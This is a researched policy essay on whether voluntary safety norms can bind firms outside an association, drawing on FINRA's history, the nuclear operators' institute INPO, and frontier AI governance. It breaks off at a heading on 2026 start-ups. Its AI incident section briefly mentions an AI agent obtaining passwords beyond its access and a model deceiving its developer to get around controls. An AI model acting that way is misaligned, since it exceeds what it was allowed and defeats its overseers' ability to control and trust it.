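# Whether Voluntary Industry Safety Norms Can Bind Firms That Have Not Joined

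## What it means to bind a firm that has not joined

A voluntary industry safety norm is a rule of safe conduct that a private body writes for an industry and that each firm may accept or decline. Trade associations, engineering societies and small groups of leading companies all write such norms. Some of these standards bodies only publish their rules. Others, called self-regulatory organisations, also discipline members who break them, sometimes under government supervision. Airlines, chemical makers and nuclear operators have worked under voluntary norms for decades. AI developers began to do so in 2023, when several of the largest made safety commitments at the White House and four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

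Some firms always decline to join. They compete with the members without paying to meet the safety norms, and an accident at one of their plants can scare away the customers of every other firm in the industry.

The association has no direct remedy against a firm that has not joined, because its rules rest on consent. In *Day v. Asheville Tobacco Board*, a dispute about how a tobacco market divided selling time, a North Carolina court treated a board of trade's by-laws as a contract with its members, each of whom had in effect consented to every reasonable rule. A firm that never joined has given no such consent. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002) that "it goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." That case involved an arbitration agreement between a restaurant chain and an employee, and the nonparty was a federal agency, but the principle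 is general. An association cannot fine a nonmember, send inspectors into its plant, or expel it.

When people say a norm "binds" outsiders, they use the word loosely to mean that outsiders follow the norm because refusing would leave them worse off than complying. Someone other than the association has to impose the consequences of refusing.

### Five routes to an outsider

The National Electrical Code, a set of rules for wiring American buildings, shows how much influence a private text can have. The National Fire Protection Association, a voluntary organisation, publishes it. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, notes that no government has given the association any official authority. Yet it also describes state and local governments that adopt the Code as law with little or no change, laboratories that will not normally certify products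 that fall short of it, underwriters who refuse to insure buildings that do not follow it, and contractors who will not use products outside it.

The most direct way to bind a firm that has not joined is to adopt the norm into law. Legislators or regulators make the private text compulsory for everyone in the trade, a step known as legal extension. Government inspectors then enforce it, and a firm that refuses to comply risks fines or an order to stop work. ASTM's *Adoption, Reference and Use of Standards in the United States* (2016) gives the example of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, which cited the Electrical Code in its own regulations. The practice is routine in the United States, where federal regulations included more than 24,000 voluntary standards as of 2016, according to The Regulatory Review, an online publication on regulation.

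A gatekeeper can get a similar result without any law. Gatekeepers control something that other firms need, such as a market, a platform or a safety label, and can attach conditions to it. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, enforces the Code by withholding its label, so a firm that refuses to comply loses the customers who insist on the label. *Allied Tube* gives a rough idea of how much a firm can lose by being shut out. Steel producers had packed a meeting to keep a rival's plastic conduit (tubing for electrical wires) out of the 1981 Code. The jury put the rival's lost profits at $3.8m before trebling, a sum that covered only the exclusion's effect on the market and not any losses from governments making the Code law.

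Insurers and trading partners more often make it expensive for a firm to ignore a norm than forbid it from doing so. An insurer raises the firm's premium or refuses coverage, and a buyer orders from another firm. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) reports that Ford, for instance, required its suppliers to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. For a small parts maker that sells mostly to Ford, that requirement is nearly as binding as a prohibition, because losing Ford's orders would mean losing most of its sales.

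After something has gone wrong, judges and juries may treat the norm as evidence of the standard of care, the level of caution below which a firm that causes harm is negligent. The Penn Program on Regulation (2022) points to product-liability cases in particular. If a ladder breaks, a maker that never joined its trade body and skipped the body's load test might have to explain that choice to a jury. The injured customer enforces the norm by suing for damages, which are uncertain and come late.

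The last route is public opinion. Environmental groups that sponsor a voluntary programme sometimes name and shame companies to get them to join, as Potoski and Prakash (2013) describe in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on such programmes. Customers, journalists and campaigners enforce the norm, and a firm that refuses to join loses sales and goodwill. How much it loses depends on who its customers are. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that leading AI developers will depend heavily on their reputations to sell to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. A developer that gives its model away to anonymous users would lose much less by refusing.

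### Why members care, in numbers

Members have two reasons to object when a firm stays out. The first is free riding, since the outsider benefits from the members' safety spending without paying for its own. The second is shared reputation, because the public tends to judge a whole industry by one firm's accident. The best-known evidence for this comes from the chemical industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies both ideas to frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest current capability. It argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry by causing a long collapse of trust and investment, as happened to nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. Since most of that loss would fall on competitors, each developer has reason to spend too little on safety. The forecast of a collapse rests on an analogy, but the incentive behind it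 is easy to work through.

In a hypothetical industry of ten identical firms, complying with the safety norm costs each firm $10m a year and cuts its yearly risk of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident costs the firm that has it $200m. It also costs each of the nine rivals $100m, because customers leave and regulators tighten the rules for everyone.

Compliance lowers the risk by two percentage points. That is worth 2% of $200m, or $4m a year, to the firm and 2% of $900m, or $18m a year, to its nine rivals together. The industry therefore gains $22m from $10m of spending, but the firm that spends the money gets back only $4m. It stays out unless staying out costs it more than the $6m a year it would lose by complying.

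The table gives one firm's expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, under four arrangements.

| Who complies | Cost of compliance | Own accidents | Rivals' accidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| All ten firms | 10 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| The nine rivals only | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| This firm only | 10 | 2 | 27 | 39 |

Every firm would rather all ten complied than none, but would like even better to be the only one outside. Staying out saves a firm $6m whether or not the other nine comply, so a long list of members gives the tenth firm no financial reason to follow them. The nine could in principle pay it to comply, since they gain $18m if it does, but then each of them would have a reason to leave and wait for a payment too.

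The $6m is the benchmark for the five routes. If regulators catch an offender one year in ten, the fine has to exceed $60m. A gatekeeper has to control access to more than $6m of yearly profit, and a public boycott has to cost at least as much. If courts hold non-complying firms liable for every accident and complying firms for none, a 3% yearly risk of an accident means damages have to exceed $200m per accident, on top of the losses already counted.

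Insurance that covers only a firm's own $200m loss does not add to its incentive to comply. The insurer will charge a complying firm about $4m less, because that is what the lower risk is worth, but the firm would have saved that $4m without insurance, so the gap stays at $6m. An insurer that carried the losses of all ten firms would count the full $22m. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports a similar arrangement, in which insurance is compulsory and the insurer is the industry's central self-regulatory body. But somebody with legal power would have to impose the mandate, so this option depends on the first route.

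### Voluntary programmes as clubs

If joining costs a firm more than it returns, it is odd that voluntary programmes have any members. Potoski and Prakash answer that a programme works as a club, whose members meet its standard and in return may use its name. The benefit of that name is excludable, since outsiders cannot claim it, and non-rival, since one member's use leaves as much for the others. The industry's general reputation is not excludable, because nobody can stop an outsider from sharing it. A club therefore has to offer its members a further benefit, which in the invented industry would be a badge worth more than $6m a year to the firm that holds it.

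Several things limit a badge's value. Customers cannot see inside a plant, so they must trust the club's checks. Potoski and Prakash call these checks "swords": outside audits, published results and penalties for members who join and then shirk. A stricter standard makes the badge more valuable but also drives away firms that find it too expensive. As a club grows, its badge gains value at first because more people recognise the name, but a badge that every firm holds no longer distinguishes any of them. Some clubs respond by allowing partial participation, in which a firm accepts a lighter tier or only some of the norms. The LEED programme for green buildings, for example, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum.

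There is fairly good evidence that a club can change its members' conduct. In their 2005 study, Potoski and Prakash compared about 3,700 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations, even after they allowed for each facility's past record and for the possibility that better-run plants were the ones that joined. Membership was substantive, since each facility had to set up the required management system and have it audited, at a cost of between $25,000 and more than $100,000. But a club can improve its members' behaviour and still leave nearly everyone else untouched. Only 1,645 facilities in the United States had registered by 2001, in a country that had more than 122,000 large regulated facilities in the late 1990s.

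Governments can make staying out more burdensome without changing any law. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms that joined its voluntary 33/50 programme, but research cited in Potoski and Prakash's review found that inspection rates rose by 8% for firms that did not take part and fell by 6.6% for those that did.

Potoski and Prakash also take seriously a less flattering account of why members care. Industries sometimes set up programmes to persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary. An accident at an outside firm undermines that argument, so even a club with weak standards has a motive to bring outsiders in.

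### Incidents, near misses and evaluations in AI

An AI association could ask its members to report what goes wrong and to test models before release. Both requests depend on definitions that are still unsettled.

In an incident report, a developer or user tells a regulator, or another body that collects such reports, about an event that caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. This definition requires actual harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near miss as an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so under different conditions.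 It would be a near miss, for example, if an AI agent obtained passwords it should not have and an engineer shut it down before it used them.

What a developer has to disclose depends heavily on whether near misses count as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that they disagree on this. The EU's AI Act ties its reporting duty mainly to harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, also covers one kind of event that may come before any harm: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. International aviation rules have long required no-blame investigations of near misses (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026), but Sidhu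 and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it fails, usually under controlled conditions and before release. Evaluations test for failures that somebody has already thought of, and incident reports cover the rest. Outsiders with access to a model can evaluate it without its developer's cooperation, but they can't learn of an incident that only the developer has seen until the developer reports it.

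Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make all of this harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and assessed who could operate each one. Cloud platforms came out strongest, with ten of the twenty as primary levers, because they see every request they process and can cut a customer off. Google's cloud service, for instance, keeps 60 days of prompts and responses for certain models, regardless of what the models' developers do with such data. Industry self-regulation had one primary lever, a shared commitment to let others read models' reasoning. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he defined self-regulation narrowly, excluding independent certifiers. Still, the gap is wide, and it fits the consent rule that a voluntary body can bind its members but not a provider that declines to join or a person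 who runs a downloaded model at home.

A company that publishes an open-weight model is usually easy to find and often has corporate customers, so pressure can work on it before release. After release, the company no longer controls the copies. A user can retrain one to remove the safeguards and run it on private hardware, where no platform can suspend an account or keep a log. That user probably has no insurer to answer to and no reputation at stake. Legislators and courts still have authority over the user, but someone must first discover that the user exists. Ansari's fallback is control over the chips, which no association of AI developers can impose on people who buy their own.

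## US stockbrokers: from worse prices for outsiders to compulsory membership

Nearly every US brokerage firm must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation. Proposals for a similar body for AI developers, including a standards authority planned in 2026, use it as a model. But membership was voluntary when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), opened in 1939, and it became compulsory only in 1983. For more than forty years, the association relied heavily on worse prices for outsiders to bring firms in. From the mid-1960s, the government also ran a separate regulator for firms that still refused to join.

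### The Maloney Act and the lost discount

American brokers had regulated themselves long before that. The New York Stock Exchange traces its roots to an agreement among brokers in 1792. An exchange can discipline its members because it controls the place where they trade. Nobody had that kind of control over the over-the-counter market, where firms deal directly with one another.

In 1938 the U.S. Congress passed the Maloney Act, which allowed associations of broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the markets. Membership was voluntary, but a registered association had to write rules against fraud and unfair dealing, and to expel, suspend, fine or censure members who broke them.

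The Act allowed the association to forbid its members to deal with a nonmember except at the prices, commissions and terms they offered the general public. The NASD adopted such a rule, so firms that stayed out did not get the trade discounts that members gave each other. Competitors who agree to charge a rival more would normally risk an antitrust suit, but the Act's section on these associations overrode any conflicting federal law then in force.

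A hypothetical trade shows how the rule could hurt a firm outside the association. A member sells a certain share to the public at $20.00 and to fellow members at $19.50. Two other brokerages, one inside the association and one outside, each have a customer who will pay $20.00 a share for 10,000 shares. The brokerage inside the association buys the shares for $195,000, sells them for $200,000 and keeps $5,000. The outsider has to pay $200,000, so it makes nothing. It could ask its customer for $20.50 a share, but any member would sell the customer the shares at $20.00.

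The penalty grows with the amount of business an outsider does with members. In the hypothetical ten-firm industry, staying out saved a firm $6m a year. With a lost discount of 50 cents a share, a brokerage would have to buy 12 million shares a year from members to cancel out a saving of that size. A firm that sold directly to the public and bought little from other dealers would lose very little under the rule.

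By 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered broker-dealers, or 82%, had joined. The discount can't explain all of these memberships, since some firms surely had other reasons to join. After more than twenty years of the discount, roughly a thousand firms still had not joined.

Congress saw the danger in letting established dealers decide who got the discount, so it required the association to admit any broker-dealer in the over-the-counter business, apart from those with certain disciplinary records, unless the SEC accepted a narrower membership rule. The association had to give a rejected applicant a hearing and specific grounds, and the SEC could order it to admit the firm. Without the duty to admit firms, members could have used the discount rule to shut out new competitors, much as the steel producers tried to use the Electrical Code to shut out plastic conduit.

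### A government regulator for the firms that refused

Outsiders were still subject to federal fraud law, which the 1938 Act tightened for every over-the-counter dealer, but they largely escaped inspection. The SEC carried out more than 1,000 inspections a year in the late 1940s but only about 700 in 1953, after Congress began cutting its budget, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Office of Compliance Inspections and Examinations (OCIE)*. In 1954 the SEC's chairman proposed sharing the work with the states, the exchanges and the NASD. His regional administrators objected that no southern state could do close to a third of the inspections it would need to do, and the NASD's programme still depended heavily on volunteers.

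In 1963, a large SEC study of the securities markets reported that nobody was examining broker-dealers outside the NASD. The SEC suggested making them join. Congress chose instead to have the SEC inspect them to an equivalent level, and laid the basis for this in the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964*. This was a form of legal extension, because the outsiders would face requirements like the members' without joining.

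SEC staff spent much of 1965 working out how to copy the NASD's programme, and a new Branch of Non-NASD Regulation was conducting examinations by the middle of 1966. The scheme, which became known as SECO, for "SEC Only", closed the gap, but it took examiners away from the much larger NASD membership to check on a fairly small group of holdouts, many of them little firms. In 1969, as a crisis in brokers' record-keeping came to a head and complaints against brokers tripled, the SEC's New York office had ten examiners to cover 2,000 member firms and review 1,700 SECO reports. Some regional offices unofficially gave priority to SECO firms and to examinations prompted by a specific suspicion.

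The SEC asked to end the programme, which closed at the end of 1983. The SEC Historical Society describes SECO as expensive, time-consuming and in some respects unfair, because the legislators who had imposed it kept underfunding inspections and then complained about them. Money was short. Registered broker-dealers increased by 64% between 1980 and 1984, while the SEC's staff for overseeing self-regulatory organisations fell by 9%, according to *SEC Oversight of SROs*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Those staff did not run SECO, but an agency in that position would understandably want an industry body to pay for the examiners.

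The replacement was compulsory membership, which Congress imposed twenty years after the SEC first suggested it. Under section 15(b)(8) of the Securities Exchange Act, a registered broker-dealer may not trade unless it belongs to a registered association or trades only on an exchange of which it is a member. The clause on worse prices for nonmembers survived a rewriting of the statute in 1975, but compulsory membership left few firms to which it could apply.

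### The exemption that outgrew its purpose

The SEC kept the power to excuse firms from joining, and one group used an exemption to stay out for decades. In 1965 the SEC excused exchange members that carried no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. In 1976 it stopped counting toward that limit any money a firm made by trading for its own account through another registered broker-dealer. The SEC had in mind traders on the floor of a single exchange who did a little business elsewhere.

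High-speed computer trading turned this into a large gap. A firm that traded only its own money could now deal on dozens of venues, in unlimited amounts, and still qualify. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) counted 64 broker-dealers outside FINRA in April 2023. Of these, 45 placed orders in listed shares that month. They traded about $405bn off exchanges, or 5.6% of the market's total, and another $262bn on exchanges they did not belong to. One firm accounted for $222bn of the off-exchange trades, so the number of firms outside FINRA was a poor guide to how much they traded.

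FINRA also lacked information about what these firms were doing. Its members must report their trades in US Treasury securities to a central database. Seven nonmembers traded more than $6tn of Treasuries in 2022 on platforms that had to identify them, but the firms did not have to report the trades themselves. FINRA learned of a nonmember's trade only if a member was on the other side or ran the platform.

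Opponents of a change argued that FINRA membership would cost these firms too much and add little, since the exchanges already supervised them and had hired FINRA to do part of the work. The SEC was not persuaded, because under those contracts FINRA had to apply each exchange's rules as that exchange interpreted them and had less freedom to choose what to examine or investigate than it had with its own members.

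The SEC first proposed narrowing the exemption in 2015 and did so in August 2023. Gary Gensler, then its chair, complained in the SEC's announcement that firms were relying on an exemption "older than the cell phone era". Two small exceptions remain, one for orders that an exchange passes to another venue to comply with rules protecting the best available price, and one for the stock part of a combined stock-and-option order. Other firms that traded away from their own exchanges had until September 6, 2024 to join.

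### How FINRA governs its members

FINRA dates from 2007, when the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm. It is a private non-profit company, and the government neither funds it nor chooses its leaders. It drafts rules and submits them to the SEC, which can approve or reject them and can later add to or delete them. The SEC must also be able to justify leaving existing rules unchanged. In July 2026 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, told the SEC to reconsider a company's request to change or abolish three FINRA arbitration rules because the SEC had not properly explained its refusal, as Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) reports.

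FINRA's examiners visit member firms, and its enforcement department brings charges. A panel within FINRA hears the case, and the losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. FINRA can impose a fine but cannot sue to collect it, so if a broker refuses to pay, the SEC has to go to court.

FINRA's authority extends to some people who never agreed to it. Eric Smith owned most of a Michigan company whose subsidiary was a FINRA member, but he declined to register himself. Through a routine examination and investor complaints, FINRA discovered that he had been directing the subsidiary's bond sales with misleading documents. It ordered him to repay $130,000 and barred him from working with any member firm. He objected that a private body could not discipline someone who had never joined.

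In *Smith v. SEC* (2026), the Sixth Circuit rejected that argument. Congress gave FINRA power over "persons associated with" a member and defined the phrase to include anyone who directly or indirectly controls one. The judges treated Smith's complaint about consent as mainly an objection to Congress's decision. The statute therefore creates a clear exception to the rule that an association's authority comes from its members' agreement.

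### Alpine and the limits of private power

When membership was voluntary, an expelled firm could still trade on worse terms, but once membership became compulsory, expulsion could put it out of business. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, faced that risk in its dispute with FINRA.

In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop, repay more than $2.3m, and leave the industry. Alpine sued that October, arguing that FINRA's powers were unconstitutional. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, officials there concluded that it had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4m in unreasonable fees. They opened an expedited proceeding to expel it, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. An expedited expulsion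 could take effect before the SEC reviewed the case.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The case concerned the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may give governmental power to a private body only if a government agency supervises that body. Two of the three judges concluded that expelling a firm without prior SEC review probably violated the doctrine. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* explains that the two judges avoided the larger questions about FINRA's authority. The third judge, Justin Walker, thought FINRA violated the doctrine whenever it enforced federal law without the SEC's initial approval.

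The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that expedited expulsions wait for SEC review. This change partly restores the Maloney Act's original safeguard, under which a member's request for SEC review automatically suspended a punishment until the SEC decided. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress removed that clause in 1975, eight years before membership became compulsory.

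Alpine did much worse with its broader claims. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and found that she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned jury trials. She held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, and that the president need not appoint its officers. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

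Critics reply that the SEC's supervision is limited. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC reviews a record built in FINRA's own proceedings, where the accused has fewer chances to present evidence than in court. SEC review can also be slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing took another two, all over sanctions of a little more than $70,000. The alliance is not neutral, since it campaigns against the powers of federal agencies, but a ten-year wait is a weakness in a system defended on the grounds that a public agency checks the private one.

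Black's case was before the Fourth Circuit in mid-2026. Two other brokerages, Boustead Securities and Sutter Securities, sued FINRA in Delaware that April (InvestmentNews, *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*, 2026). In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA may impose fines through its own disciplinary process (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). So far the courts have mostly upheld FINRA's powers, but largely because the SEC can overrule it. FINRA relied on this in the Smith case, telling the judges that it acts "subordinately" to the SEC, and Smith then dropped his claim that Congress had delegated too much.

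### What the industry built and what Congress added

Brokers needed the government's help to regulate themselves, though FINRA's admirers tend to present it as an example of an industry that learned to police itself. The table separates what brokers contributed from what the government had to provide.

| Part of the system | From the industry | From Congress or the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Drafting and trade knowledge | Approval, and power to change the rules |
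| Examinations | Examiners and money | A legal duty to examine members |
| Worse prices for outsiders | The rule, and members willing to follow it | Permission to adopt it |
| Compulsory membership | Nothing | Section 15(b)(8) |
| Power over owners who never joined | Investigation and hearing | The definition of an associated person |
| Collecting unpaid fines | Nothing | Lawsuits by the SEC |

Private dealers set up the NASD in 1939 under a statute that Congress had passed a year earlier so that such a body could exist. Judge Howell wrote that they did so "without any government intervention", which is correct in the sense that mattered to her, since no official founded or ran the association. Once it was running, however, the association did not always act on its own initiative. The SEC (1963) found that the NASD's policy on markups, the amounts dealers add to the price of a security, was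 a response to "official prodding".

The industry still contributed a great deal, since it paid for most of the work and knew the trade. Judging by the SECO years, the SEC would probably have struggled badly to do the same job for every firm. The discount rule also comes closest in this history to a voluntary norm that reached outsiders through private pressure. It needed only the government's permission, and most firms joined before membership was compulsory.

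That pressure depended on securities dealers constantly buying from one another. AI developers sell mainly to customers rather than to one another, so an association made up only of developers would have few discounts to withhold from a firm that stayed out, unless the companies that rent out computing power also joined.

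## Nuclear power: an operators' institute and the start-ups outside it

Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without a law requiring it, whereas Congress had to compel the last stockbrokers to join a self-regulatory body. INPO is a non-profit organisation that writes standards for running reactors, inspects its members' plants and grades them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses those plants, included a chapter by INPO in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. In that chapter, dated January 2025, INPO reports 22 members, including every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

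### How every utility came to join

In March 1979, part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. That October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December.

The accident threatened companies that had nothing to do with it. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told other utility heads that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", and Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote both and add an economic reason for the fear. Power companies can generate electricity without nuclear power, so after another accident the public could close every reactor and still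 have electricity.

Utilities faced other pressures besides fear. In a talk at Stanford, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), former INPO head James Ellis attributed the institute's success to factors including a shared crisis, one strong leader (W. S. Lee of Duke Power) and an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory. Joining was legally voluntary, but utilities evidently did not feel free to refuse.

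### Grades behind closed doors

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drillers, described teams of about 20 people, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from other utilities. They studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site, where they watched operators respond to simulated emergencies. INPO now alternates full reviews with smaller visits and monitors plant data between them.

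INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president privately shows the chief executives the grades by plant name, and an executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that the method was "management by embarrassment". In the commission's account, about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40% to 50% had a 2, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

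INPO originally sent its written evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis credits this change with making discussions more candid. But outsiders, including researchers and people who live near a plant, cannot check whether the plant deserved a good grade.

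INPO's reputation for toughness dates from a dispute over Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met with the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but didn't get the changes it wanted. Those concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and several top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

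Peer pressure took more than three years to work at Peach Bottom, which admirers cite as proof of its power, and a federal agency, not INPO, stopped the reactor. INPO has no legal power to close a plant. If a member ignores it, INPO can appeal to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension would be a weak threat if membership brought only inspections and embarrassment.

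### What the insurer requires

Suspension matters mostly because of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage and decontamination at its members' plants. NEIL uses INPO's findings to set premiums, so a plant with a top grade pays less. In 2011 NEIL's staff had to visit INPO's offices to read the grades. INPO's members have since instructed INPO to give NEIL copies of the evaluation reports.

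The common claim that NEIL requires INPO membership is nearly true. According to the oil spill commission, a plant's owner had to be an active INPO member or notify NEIL promptly and show how it would arrange equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried the second option, and the commission expected NEIL's board to discuss withdrawing cover quickly if one did.

The wording of an actual policy is a little looser. Ronald Hyde, a finance manager at the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, sent the NRC the plant's policies for 2006–07 (Hyde (2007), in *Nuclear Insurance Protection*). The main policy ended automatically if INPO suspended or cancelled the plant's membership and NEIL was not told within five business days. A plant that lost its membership and reported it in time would therefore have kept its cover at first. But NEIL's board could cancel any policy on 60 days' notice, so the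 plant would have depended on the goodwill of an insurer owned by the other utilities. The policy also required the plant to report a grade of 5 within seven days and to pay any extra premium that followed.

The threat of losing cover was probably a much stronger incentive than the discount for good grades. South Texas had $2.75bn of cover at stake, and paid $1.96m a year for the main policy, which insured the first $500m. INPO had a budget of $99m in 2010 and charged its members according to how many of the country's 104 reactors they owned, which comes to roughly $1.9m a year for a two-reactor plant such as South Texas. A discount on the main policy would have paid for membership only if it removed almost the entire premium, although savings on the plant's two additional policies would have helped.

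Membership may also pay for itself, unlike safety spending in the hypothetical ten-firm industry. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10m. If INPO's advice prevents one such shutdown, the savings would cover several years of a two-reactor plant's dues.

NEIL also gave each utility a direct stake in the others' accidents. If claims at any insured plant exhausted NEIL's funds, it could charge every policyholder up to ten times its annual premium. For South Texas, the maximum under NEIL's main policy was $19.6m. NEIL therefore partly resembles an insurer that carries a whole industry's losses, but it doesn't cover the largest shared loss, which is the public turning against nuclear power.

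### The regulator behind the institute

The NRC supports INPO less visibly, by accepting its accreditation programme as a way of meeting a federal training rule. Since 1993, the rule has required nuclear plants to train their staff to a set standard. A five-person panel decides whether to renew each utility's accreditation, normally every six years. At least three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC nominates some panel members and can observe the panels' meetings. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place called accreditation the one part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation.

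Accreditation is a mild form of legal extension, because the training rule does not order anyone to join INPO. If INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule and the utility does not report the violation, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

The NRC checks whether a plant complies with the law, while INPO assesses whether it is run as well as the best plants. Michael King, the NRC's senior staff official, said at a conference session that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant declining before the NRC did, even though the plant met every federal requirement (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026, transcript).

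That record is now used as an argument for fewer inspections. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans to cut them on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture is strong. Nieh has worked for the NRC, a nuclear utility and INPO, so he knows the system well but is also an insider. If the NRC relies more on INPO's judgement, the public will depend more on grades it cannot see. The argument also applies only to the plants that INPO inspects.

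### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors have improved greatly since 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that the fleet produced less than half of its possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. No American reactor has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. The oil spill commission found that collective radiation measures had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level.

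Two studies bear more directly on INPO. Camacho describes 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which indicated that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. A 1996 statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which Taylor and Wolak summarise, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. A body that embarrasses the owners of bad plants ought to produce that pattern, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

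Taylor and Wolak think INPO was a major factor, but they list several others:

- The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident.
- A research institute funded by utilities developed common safety guidelines.
- Mergers and management contracts cut the number of companies operating reactors from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which spread the methods of the better operators.
- Some states began to reward plants for running more of the time.
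- Wholesale electricity markets later gave owners a similar incentive.

Most of the mergers came too late to explain the improvement that the 1996 study found. The NRC's reforms began at about the same time as INPO, so timing cannot separate their effects. Researchers cannot compare members with non-members either, because every utility joined. Potoski and Prakash could test the effect of ISO 14001 only because most of the factories in their study had not adopted it.

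Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that seldom shuts down is usually well run, but its owner might also be running it when it should be shut down. Taylor and Wolak worry about this in wholesale markets, where a reactor that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run can sometimes sell its power for $3,000. Serious accidents are so rare that four decades without one does not prove that plants are safe. INPO began a new round of reviews in 2003 after leaks at several plants corroded parts that hold in the reactor's pressurised coolant. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

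INPO probably made plants safer, mainly by forcing the worst operators to improve. It is very hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the NRC.

### The start-ups of 2026

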